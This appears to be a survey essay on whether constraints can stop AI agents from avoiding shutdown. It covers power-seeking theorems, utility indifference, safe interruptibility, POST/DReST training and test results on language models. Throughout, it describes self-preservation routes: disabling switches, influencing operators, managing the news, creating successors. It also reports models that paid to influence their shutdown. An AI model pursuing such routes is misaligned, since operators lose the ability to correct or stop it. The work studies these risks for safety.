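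Permitted moves can also combine into a forbidden result. In Schneider's file example, reading a file and sending a message are each harmless alone, but a program that reads a file and then sends a message may leak the file's contents. Schneider's monitor records whether the program has read a file and forbids sending only after it has. In a Markov decision process, the designer would include this history in the state, so that sending before a read and sending after one are different transitions.

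This solution requires the designer to know which combinations are dangerous. Ten permitted actions over a run of 20 steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to check. The designer can avoid checking them by finding a condition that is true at the start, that no permitted step can make false, and that rules out the bad result. But such a condition may be difficult to find, and checking each permitted action in isolation is not a substitute.

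Melo and colleagues give the example of a language model that always stops after a fixed number of steps and can pass every output to the judge. When a programmer puts that model in a loop to make an agent, the agent may never stop, and the judge's approval of each output does not guarantee that the whole series is acceptable. They propose that the complete system should also have to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible again to check the system, although the check may still take too long to be practical.

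### What the undecidability results prove

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from the halting problem that no constraint could contain a sufficiently capable AI. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly.

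The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I without any contact with the outside world, then performs an operation that harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could determine whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

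To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that its language includes at least one explicit operation that harms people. They count a control as containment only if it stops the machine whenever it would cause harm and lets it act otherwise. They prove that no single algorithm can do this in every case.

A designer could give up the second half of that definition and use a checker that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe. Such a checker would refuse some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The theorem does not rule it out, and a permitted list has the same bias towards refusal.

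The designer could also remove the harmful operation. Without it, nobody could write the program that the proof relies on. If the operation had to stay in the language, a monitor could halt any program that was about to perform it, without predicting anything. In the real world, however, no single instruction is labelled "harm people", so the designer would again have to describe everything the rule should cover.

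*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that the paper's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It also grants that a complex program may be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem makes prediction impossible.

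Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs but dismissed them, arguing that problems such as epidemics and poverty are too complex for machines limited enough for existing verification methods. Their theorem does not establish this claim about how useful restricted systems would be.

Other undecidability results also leave room for guarantees. Melo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI satisfies a given judge function. But they also show that designers can build an unlimited number of AIs that do, by starting with components that have the required property and combining them only through operations that preserve it. Nayebi shows that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction and shutdown. However, an auditor can certify safety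 for a fixed number of steps, though not beyond them, using a randomised algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He accepts that it may be possible to check one fixed, finite system, but denies that the result carries over to later versions of the system. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety.

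Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless allows that the theorem may not apply if the system can use only a small, fixed set of permitted modifications. Melo and colleagues propose a construction that shows how this could work. If a designer proves that each permitted modification preserves a safety property, no sequence of those modifications can destroy it. This restriction also limits how much the system can improve itself, because it excludes even safe modifications outside the set.

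## What the power-seeking theorems say about transitions

An unblocked route matters only if agents have a reason to take it. Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would have reasons to keep existing. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) turned part of that argument into theorems about Markov decision processes. The theorems relate the transitions available in an environment to the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown. A designer might therefore hope to use them to remove the tendency to avoid shutdown by deleting transitions.

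### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Let V*(s) be the highest expected discounted total the agent can earn from state s under R. Power is an average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

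Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either its present state or a neighbouring one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more power on average.

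### An agent with four places to end

A simplified version of Turner and colleagues' main example shows what deleting transitions does. An agent in a corridor can shut down, go left into a room with one state where it can stay forever, or go right into a room with two such states. The agent is completely patient, so only its long-run average reward counts (the limit as γ approaches 1). It therefore chooses whichever of the four end states has the highest reward.

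If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest. Shutdown is best with probability 1/4, and the agent avoids it with probability 3/4. (In the original example, the agent can also alternate between two states in the left-hand room, which lowers the probability for shutdown to about 0.235 when rewards are uniform.)

If the designer deletes the right-hand room, shutdown is best with probability 1/2. Before the deletion, out of 100 agents with random goals, about 25 would shut down, 25 would go left and 50 would go right. After it, about half of those 50 shut down, and the other half still avoid shutdown by going left instead.

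With k end states besides shutdown, avoiding shutdown is best with probability k/(k + 1).

| End states besides shutdown | Shutdown is best | Avoiding shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Deleting 90 of 99 alternatives to shutdown reduces the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown only from 99% to 90%. Deleting the last alternative reduces the share from 50% to zero, because shutdown is then the only possible outcome.

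The left-hand room has the same power as shutdown, 1/2, because each leads to a single end state. By this measure, an agent that must do one task forever is no more powerful than one that is switched off. The theorems are about the number of futures an agent can choose between, and shutdown matters in them because it usually leaves only one.

### What "most reward functions" means

The corridor example uses random rewards, but the theorems also cover a single, known reward function. Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging that function's rewards among the states, a set they call its orbit. Roughly, they count an action as optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the action over its rival as favour the rival. If the rewards of the four end states are 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 rearrangements. The 4 is assigned to shutdown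 in six of them, to the left-hand state in six and to a right-hand state in 12.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If going left is better than going right under some reward function, swapping the reward of the left-hand state with that of one right-hand state makes going right better. Each reward function that makes left better therefore has a partner that makes right better, and no two share a partner, so right is better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as left. Right can be better under more of them, because if the highest reward is on the other right-hand state, going right is better both before and after the swap.

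This argument requires a symmetry in the environment. The futures available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other. Making the copy means swapping some pairs of states and leaving the rest unchanged. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room and one extra state.

Turner and colleagues derive a broader result for patient agents. If such an agent can reach several states in which it could stay forever, then under most reward functions it will not end up in any particular one of them. It may still pass through that state on the way to another. But it cannot leave a shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. In one Pac-Man position they describe, going left means immediate death, while the other directions keep thousands of patterns of play open. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most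 of them do not resemble the game's score.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they only conjecture that the results extend from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. They also acknowledge that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

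### Why deleting power is the wrong target

Removing every transition that increases an agent's power can leave most agents' behaviour unchanged. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a patient agent with uniform random rewards chooses between a state with power 3/4 and a state with power 2/3. Going to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. Most of these agents would therefore act the same if the route to the more powerful state were deleted.

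An agent's power can also grow while every transition stays the same. In another example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can reach five end states, but two of them each require one particular action among an astronomical number of others. They adjust their measure of power to use only the policies the agent knows about. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, its power is 3/4, and if it finds all five, its power is 5/6. A constraint covering only the three known routes would leave the other two open.

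### Whether the state graph is a modelling choice

All these results depend on the number of states, and different people could divide the same environment into different states. If a modeller merges all of Pac-Man's ways of surviving into a single state called "alive", surviving no longer leads to more states than dying. If the modeller splits "game over" into an enormous number of variants, most reward functions favour dying. Critics have objected that the modeller therefore decides the result by choosing the graph.

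Turner replies that once engineers have fixed an agent's inputs and outputs, the behaviour of the environment determines the graph. Whether the agent can distinguish an enormous number of versions of "game over" is then a factual question, and for Pac-Man the answer is no. Critics answer that the engineers still had to choose the inputs and outputs. Turner agrees that many designs may be reasonable, but says that predictions should be about the ones people are likely to build.

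His reply also applies to constraints. Merging or deleting states in a diagram can make the tendency look weaker without changing what the robot can do. A deletion constrains the robot only if it corresponds to something the robot can no longer do.

A harder objection arises if we add to every state a log of all the agent's actions so far. The log affects nothing else, but two different sequences of actions can now never lead to the same state. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, the graph becomes a tree that branches equally at every point. With independent random rewards, every state then has the same power.

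In the corridor example, suppose the agent has three commands available at every step and ten steps left after its first move. Each first move then leads to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible logs. This includes shutdown, because the log keeps recording commands even when they no longer do anything. A random goal about the final log makes shutdown the best first move with probability 1/3, the same as for each room, so the bias against shutdown disappears even though the agent can do everything it could do before.

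The critic who raised this objection finds it absurd that adding a log could make Bostrom's thesis stop applying to a world. He concludes that independent random rewards are the wrong way to represent "a wide range of final goals". He would weight each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it, which would probably favour simple goals.

Turner accepts the calculation but points out that goals about the original states still exist in the larger graph. Those goals don't depend on the log, and they favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. Random rewards over the new states produce a different population of goals, nearly all of which depend on the log's contents. Turner agrees that there is no instrumental convergence among these. He also objects that the log, unlike any ordinary recording, goes on recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed. A robot filmed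 by a security camera can no longer affect the video once it is destroyed.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which goals to count. That choice doesn't follow from the list of available transitions, so nobody can determine the strength of a convergent tendency from the graph alone.

### Goals about whole histories

The log is an example of a more general problem. If goals can depend on everything an agent has done, any behaviour can be optimal. For any policy, we can write a reward function that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. One such function makes it optimal for a robot to twitch forever, and another makes it optimal to always pick the action whose name comes first in the alphabet.

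Staying in existence is useful for many goals about states because it lets an agent choose among more of them. It gives no such advantage when the goal is a random preference among histories and every first move leads to equally many of them. The corridor example meets the second condition only if histories include the ineffective commands the agent issues after shutdown. If histories end at shutdown, there is only one shutdown history, compared with 118,098 through the two rooms, so the chance that shutdown is best for a random goal is 1 in 118,099.

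People rarely give machines arbitrary preferences over sequences of commands. They want parcels delivered or cans collected, and a robot can usually do more of either if it keeps running. Turner therefore expects instrumental convergence to appear in practice even though it disappears for most unstructured goals about histories. His expectation depends on which goals people are likely to choose, and the theorems do not model that.

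### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents need not be optimal to tend to seek power. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If more settings direct it towards keeping its options open than towards giving them up, it will keep them open under most settings.

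The corridor agent shows why the argument does not require optimality. Suppose the agent always goes to the end state with the lowest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the lowest, so the agent still avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. The same is true of an agent that picks the better of two randomly chosen end states. But the argument does not apply to a machine with a timer that shuts it down after an hour, whatever its reward function, because that machine is not retargetable in this respect.

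Turner has since argued that instrumental convergence depends on how an AI selects its plans. An AI that imitates a careful warehouse worker might have the same transitions available as one that searches for the highest reward, yet never consider covering its off switch. This design would remove the motive, but only as long as the AI kept selecting plans that way.

### Which premises the critics reject

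The philosopher Gallow, in a draft of *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects the inference from keeping options open to the particular goals on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for her. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to favour either. When there are three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one.

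Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires and acts that lead to more choices later. In one of his examples, she can either take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If she can commit to a plan, she will probably wait on the first day, because all but one of the plans begin with waiting. This agrees with the corridor example.

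But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. If Sia, Gallow's agent, is very disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life, so the bias against chance would count against survival. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a single state with a single reward, whereas Sia has desires about the whole world, which can carry on in different ways after she is gone. Gallow's result therefore limits what we can infer about survival from the theorems, but it doesn't contradict them.

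Tarsney questions whether we can always rank options by power. He also thinks the earlier theorems assume too much, since they require an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards and, in some cases, a particular kind of environment. He instead considers decision trees in which an agent can have any preferences over the final outcomes. He calls one position more powerful than another if it lets the agent produce every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position.

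Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

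| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it can rule one outcome out | Chance of success if it can promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| One particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. A designer who wanted to forbid whichever option gave more power would have to know which kind of agent they were dealing with. This problem largely disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Nearly every agent would want that power, unless it already had very good prospects or gaining the power had serious downsides.

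Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that counting rearranged goals does not predict what an agent will do. An agent acts on the goals it has, and we need a reason to think it could easily have had the rearranged ones. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearranged preferences that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a capable AI with reasonably good training might be similar.

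He also argues that the counting argument undermines its own conclusion. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. With 30 Dreamland states and three others in the corridor example, a Dreamland state is best with probability 30/33, or about 91%. If this prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states doesn't predict its behaviour well.

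The corridor example supports the second possibility. If the agent values all 30 Dreamland states equally, they count as one, and the probability of choosing Dreamland falls back to 1/4. Likewise, if the two right-hand states differ only in wall colour and the agent doesn't care about colour, shutdown is best with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. These probabilities therefore depend heavily on the rewards being independent.

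Thorstad has not shown that real training produces agents with harmless goals. Turner and colleagues suspect it may be hard to specify reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Which of them is right depends on how training works, and we cannot learn that from the orbit of a reward function or the graph of an environment.

### What a designer can infer

The theorems support the claim that removing alternatives to shutdown can make avoiding shutdown the best choice for fewer goals. This discourages avoidance but doesn't block it, since an agent can still choose any alternative that remains. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. If a designer reduced the number of alternatives from 99 to one, avoidance would be less common among random goals, but some goals would still favour it.

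The last row of the corridor table is a case of blocking, because shutdown is the only end state and no policy can avoid it. The agent could still be useful. A designer could let it work in either room for a fixed number of steps, after which both rooms lead to shutdown, so the agent could choose between tasks but could not keep running. This result is guaranteed because there is no other exit, regardless of how many goals favour shutdown. The designer would need to show that the real environment has no exit missing from the graph.

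The symmetry condition is sufficient for the theorems, but breaking it doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose both room doors are faulty, so that an agent trying to enter either room has a 1% chance of being shut down instead. The rooms no longer contain an exact copy of the shutdown option, since every attempt to enter them carries some chance of shutdown. But an agent that prefers a room to shutdown also prefers a 99% chance of that room to certain shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is still best with probability 3/4.

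Tarsney's result about larger sets of possibilities also applies to the constraint itself, because an agent without the constraint can do everything it could do under it, and more. If some permitted action lifts the constraint without the agent giving anything up, a random agent is more likely than not to prefer lifting it. A rule that deletes the right-hand room therefore also has to delete every transition that would let the agent restore the room.

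## Self-preservation

When someone wants to switch an agent off, the agent can keep its work going by disabling the switch, influencing whether anyone presses it, or leaving behind something that continues the work. A constraint blocks self-preservation only if it makes all three impossible. They depend on different transitions, so a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

### What would have to be impossible

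Of the ways an agent can preserve itself, disabling its off switch is the easiest to define. A designer has blocked this route if no policy can reach a state in which the switch does not work. A monitor with a good enough model can enforce that.

Influence over the switch is much harder to rule out. An agent has no influence only if the chance that someone presses the switch at any given moment is the same under every policy. Almost no useful off switch meets this condition, because operators decide whether to press it based on what the agent does. An agent can make a press less likely by working well or by hiding its mistakes. The designer could leave the decision to a timer or a lottery, but then nobody could stop an agent that had begun to do harm. If a human controls the switch, the designer can ban particular forms of influence, such as private messages to the operators, but cannot rule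 out all influence.

A successor could be an exact copy on another computer, a new program, or a person the agent has paid or persuaded to continue its work. Successors are especially important for programs because, as Bostrom remarks, software may care less about keeping any one body than about whether its goals continue to be pursued. An agent with a successor could leave the switch alone and lose very little. For example, on a 100-step job, the parcel robot could spend five steps setting up a second robot to take over after a shutdown. It would then score 95 with a working switch, compared with 75 without a successor.

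To block copying, a designer has to remove every transition that moves the agent's code or parameters to a machine the operators do not control. A monitor can check for such transfers on the channels it covers. Successors in general are harder to exclude, because an agent allowed to write software or send messages can create one through steps that each look like ordinary work.

### A fixed lifetime and a switch out of reach

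If a clock that the agent cannot touch cuts the agent's power after a fixed number of steps, no policy can keep the agent running past that limit. The shutdown also requires no human decision. But an operator may want to stop the agent earlier, and until the limit arrives the agent still has an incentive to prevent that. If people can grant extensions, the agent can also try to persuade them to do so. Forbidding extensions removes that opportunity, but then no job can run longer than the limit.

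A fixed lifetime does not prevent an agent from creating successors, and it can give the agent more reason to create them. An agent that will stop tonight but wants parcels delivered next year can serve that goal only through something that outlasts it. An agent whose goal counts only what happens before tonight has no such reason to create a successor. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a 2026 paper on training agents to accept shutdown, mentions Dalrymple's proposal to give agents time-bounded goals so that they prefer to shut down after some period. Such a goal could remove the motive to create successors as well as the motive to keep the original machine running, but only if the agent really has that goal. A fixed lifetime enforced by a clock works regardless of the agent's goals, but it limits only the machine that the clock controls.

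An agent cannot disable an off switch that is in a locked room and isolated from everything the agent can affect. This guarantee depends on how well the designer knows what the agent can affect. The agent may still be able to mislead the person holding the key, and the switch would not stop a copy of the agent running in another building.

| Route | Fixed lifetime with an outside clock | Switch outside the agent's reach |
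|---|---|---|
| Disabling the switch | Blocks running past the limit, but not interference with an earlier shutdown | Blocks it |
| Influencing the decision | Blocks it at the limit if nobody can grant an extension | Does not block it |
| Leaving a copy or successor | Does not block it | Does not block it |

Because neither measure covers all three routes, many researchers have tried to design agents that would gain nothing by using them.

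### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's score so that shutting down is always worth the same as carrying on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015).

Let A be the score the agent expects if nobody presses the switch, B the score it expects if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. Without a correction, its expected score is (1 − p)A + pB. If A is greater than B, the agent gains by making p smaller. The designer therefore adds A − B to the score whenever the agent shuts down:

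(1 − p)A + p(B + A − B) = A.

The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The correction has to be exact, because the agent gains a little by avoiding shutdown if the correction is slightly too small, and by causing shutdown if it is slightly too large.

The same equation explains the best-known fault. An agent that gains nothing from preventing a shutdown also gains nothing from keeping the shutdown switch working. It will not spend a step repairing a broken switch, and it will cut the switch's cable if the cable blocks its shortest route to a parcel. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, cites Soares and colleagues for the point that such agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. They also have no reason to ensure that any machines they build will respond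 to one.

Another fault is that the agent acts as if it will certainly never be shut down, because only A matters to it. Thornley notes that it will make long-term investments even when it is extremely likely to be shut down before they yield returns. For example, it will choose 10 points next year over 1 point today even if its operators have announced that they will switch it off tonight.

Soares and colleagues also found an incentive they call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss at noon decides whether the afternoon will bring 100 points or 20. If the switch has nothing to do with the coin, A is the average, 60. But the agent could arrange in the morning for someone to press the switch whenever the coin lands on the 20-point side. The afternoon is then worth 100 points whenever nobody presses the switch, so A rises to 100, and the correction raises the value of shutdown to match. The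 agent would give up as many as 40 points for this arrangement, although it doesn't improve the afternoon.

Utility indifference therefore removes the agent's simple motive for making a press of the switch less likely, but it doesn't block any of the ways the agent could do this. It also gives the agent a new motive to link presses of the switch to bad news. Thornley points out that proposals of this kind specify what the agent should value but offer no method for training the agent to value it.

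### Safely interruptible learning

A learning agent can acquire a motive to avoid interruptions even if its designer never mentions them. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where an interruption means an operator overrides the agent's choices for a while and then lets it continue. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the agent ends up with the behaviour that would be best without any interruptions.

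Suppose a robot can either sort parcels indoors for 6 points or go out to the yard, which earns nothing in itself, and load a truck for 10. It rains on half of all days, and when it does, staff steer the robot from the yard back indoors before it can load anything. Either way, the job then ends.

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates what each action is worth in each state. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward plus the value of the *best* action in the next state. In the yard, the best action is loading, so going to the yard is worth 10 points. Rainy days don't change this value, because the estimate doesn't depend on what the robot actually does next. The robot learns to go out, and staff steer it back when it rains.

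Sarsa, a closely related method, adjusts the estimate towards the reward plus the value of the action the robot *actually takes* next. On half of all days, that action is the one the staff impose, which is worth nothing. Going to the yard is therefore worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5,

which is less than 6, so the robot learns to stay indoors where nobody interrupts it. If the yard had a gate that it could lock against the staff, it would also learn to value locking the gate. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by using the action the robot would have chosen itself in place of the one the staff imposed.

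Safe interruptibility depends on how the learning algorithm records the interruption. If the staff cut the power whenever the robot starts loading in the rain, the robot's own action fails half the time. Q-learning then lowers the value of loading to 5 points, and the robot stays indoors after all. The guarantee is also about what the agent learns in the long run, and it requires interruptions to leave the agent enough chances to try each action.

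*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that how to treat interventions matters while an agent is learning, but not when examining only the finished policy. During training, safe interruptibility removes one source of the motive to avoid interruptions, but an agent that acquired this motive in some other way could still block them.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

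Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST may prefer ten paperclips to five when both runs last equally long, but it has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour: an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Lacking a preference is weaker than finding two options equally good, since someone who finds them equally good will choose whichever one improves slightly. An agent that satisfies POST keeps choosing at random between a long run and a short one even if the long run gains a paperclip. Philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete. *Towards shutdownable agents* notes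 that the main theorems predicting interference with shutdown all assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to these agents.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be very reassuring. Thornley replies that real agents almost always choose between gambles in which shutdown could come at any time, and that resisting only changes the probabilities. In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about paperclips and would make one fewer if it resisted.

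| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its choices separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown is better whether the run lasts one step or two, so the agent allows it.

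The proof also assumes what Thornley calls Neutrality, that an agent with no preference between lengths will not give up resources to make one length more likely. Thornley's example is a customer at an ice-cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. If the customer has no preference among the flavours, they will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. If resisting always uses up resources the agent could have put toward its goal, such as time or computing power, a neutral agent never resists.

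The argument does not cover some situations. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also take successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips in the runs where it survives. In that case, Thornley expects it to use as few resources as possible to resist, and in one example this raises its chance of survival by only 0.0001. Neutral agents can also manage the news, although Thornley thinks this would usually take substantial resources and be easy to notice.

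Neutrality also does not prevent an agent from influencing its operators when doing so does not set back its other goals. Suppose an agent can word a report in two equally good ways, and one makes the operators less likely to press the switch. Neutrality gives it no reason to choose either wording, and if it has no other preference, it will use the more reassuring one some of the time.

The most serious gap is that an agent might create successors. The *Towards shutdownable agents* team conceded, when asked, that POST alone does not guarantee against this, because an agent would create successors if doing so looked good enough at every possible run length. Suppose the agent also values paperclips that others make after it has shut down. A successor then improves a one-step run as well as a two-step run, so a neutral agent has a reason to build one. Thornley answers that an exact copy would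 also be neutral, while a capable copy without neutrality would be hard to produce and easier for people to notice. A neutral copy would be willing to shut down when ordered, but the operators would still have to find it.

Neutrality also makes agents reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly and have a 99% chance of staying on, or steal $2 and have a 1% chance of staying on. In either case, it earns another $100 if it stays on. Honest work brings in about $100 on average and theft about $3. But theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent stays on, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley responds that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about not stealing.

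### Training agents to be neutral

The training method is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it, and each run earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

c is the agent's score and m is the best possible score for a run of that length. Dividing by m means the agent earns as much for a perfect short run as for a perfect long one. The rest of the formula penalises repeating the same length. In it, i is the number of the current run in the series, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent had split its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times.

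Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. On the fifth run, the formula multiplies its score by 0.9², or 0.81, if it chooses the long run again, and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot plan to alternate because the runs look alike. It does best by choosing a length at random and then performing as well as it can.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved on to neural networks and a language model, which the researchers reported to be close to perfectly neutral. They later found that the order of the options in the prompts had produced part of the language-model results. In October 2026, they published new experiments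 with larger models and randomly ordered options.

On the grid, ordinarily trained agents always chose the same length, which scores 0 for neutrality. Agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75, where 1 means an even split. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, beating the ordinary agents by 11% with one learning algorithm and 17% with another. The team had not expected this and suggests that random choices kept the agents from adapting too closely to the training grids.

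For language models, the team wrote 2,048 prompts that offered a choice of shutdown times and of better or worse work. On new kinds of task, four models trained with DReST nearly always chose the better work. They scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality about shutdown times, where an even split between those times would score about 0.90.

A more demanding test measured whether the models would give up points to influence their shutdown. One prompt described a legal brief that would score 3 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one, with a 35% chance of a late shutdown. The model could write a script that raised this chance to 75% but lowered both scores by 2 points. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would always decline to write it. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models accepted such offers. In the low-gain version,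 accepting raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary training | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate in every model. General randomness does not explain this well, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that on the low-gain test. But the trained models still paid to influence their shutdown in 66% to 93% of answers on the main test. They had learned to choose almost at random between definite lengths. Thornley's proof predicts that a competent agent would carry this over to gambles, but most of the time these models did not, so the proof's assumptions evidently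 do not describe them well.

The proposal aims to remove an agent's motive to influence shutdown. In the models tested so far, the training only discourages such influence, since the models paid for it more often when they had more to gain. If the training had removed the motive, the size of the gain would not have affected how often they paid.

### Existential Indifference

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes building agents that place no value on their own continuation. Let s and s′ be two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running. If U measures how much the agent values a state and G measures how well that state achieves its final goal, Mao requires that

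U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

The agent may therefore value being switched on only as far as it serves the goal. This rules out survival as a final goal, but the agent can still have instrumental reasons to survive. The parcel robot values only parcels, so it satisfies the equation exactly, yet it still covers its switch on a 100-step job.

Mao recognises that an agent could work its way back to self-preservation like this, and adds a "Truncated Self-Reference Constraint", which forbids the agent to use "I continue to exist" as a variable in its planning. Mao argues that a strong enough reason can outweigh a preference, but cannot override a structural prohibition.

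Mao also raises the main objection. A capable planner could reintroduce the same consideration under a name such as "resource availability", "task continuity" or "operational integrity", so the prohibition would never apply. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again, but inside the agent's reasoning. Mao suggests either forbidding any variable that rises and falls with the agent's operation, whatever its name, or proving that no such redescription is possible, and calls this an open problem.

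The broader prohibition might exclude too much, because the number of parcels delivered by step 80 also depends on whether the robot is still running then. A planner that may not consider anything that depends on this cannot consider its own job. It could instead assume that it will always be running to carry out its plans, but then it would share some faults of utility indifference, such as making investments that it is unlikely to run long enough to complete.

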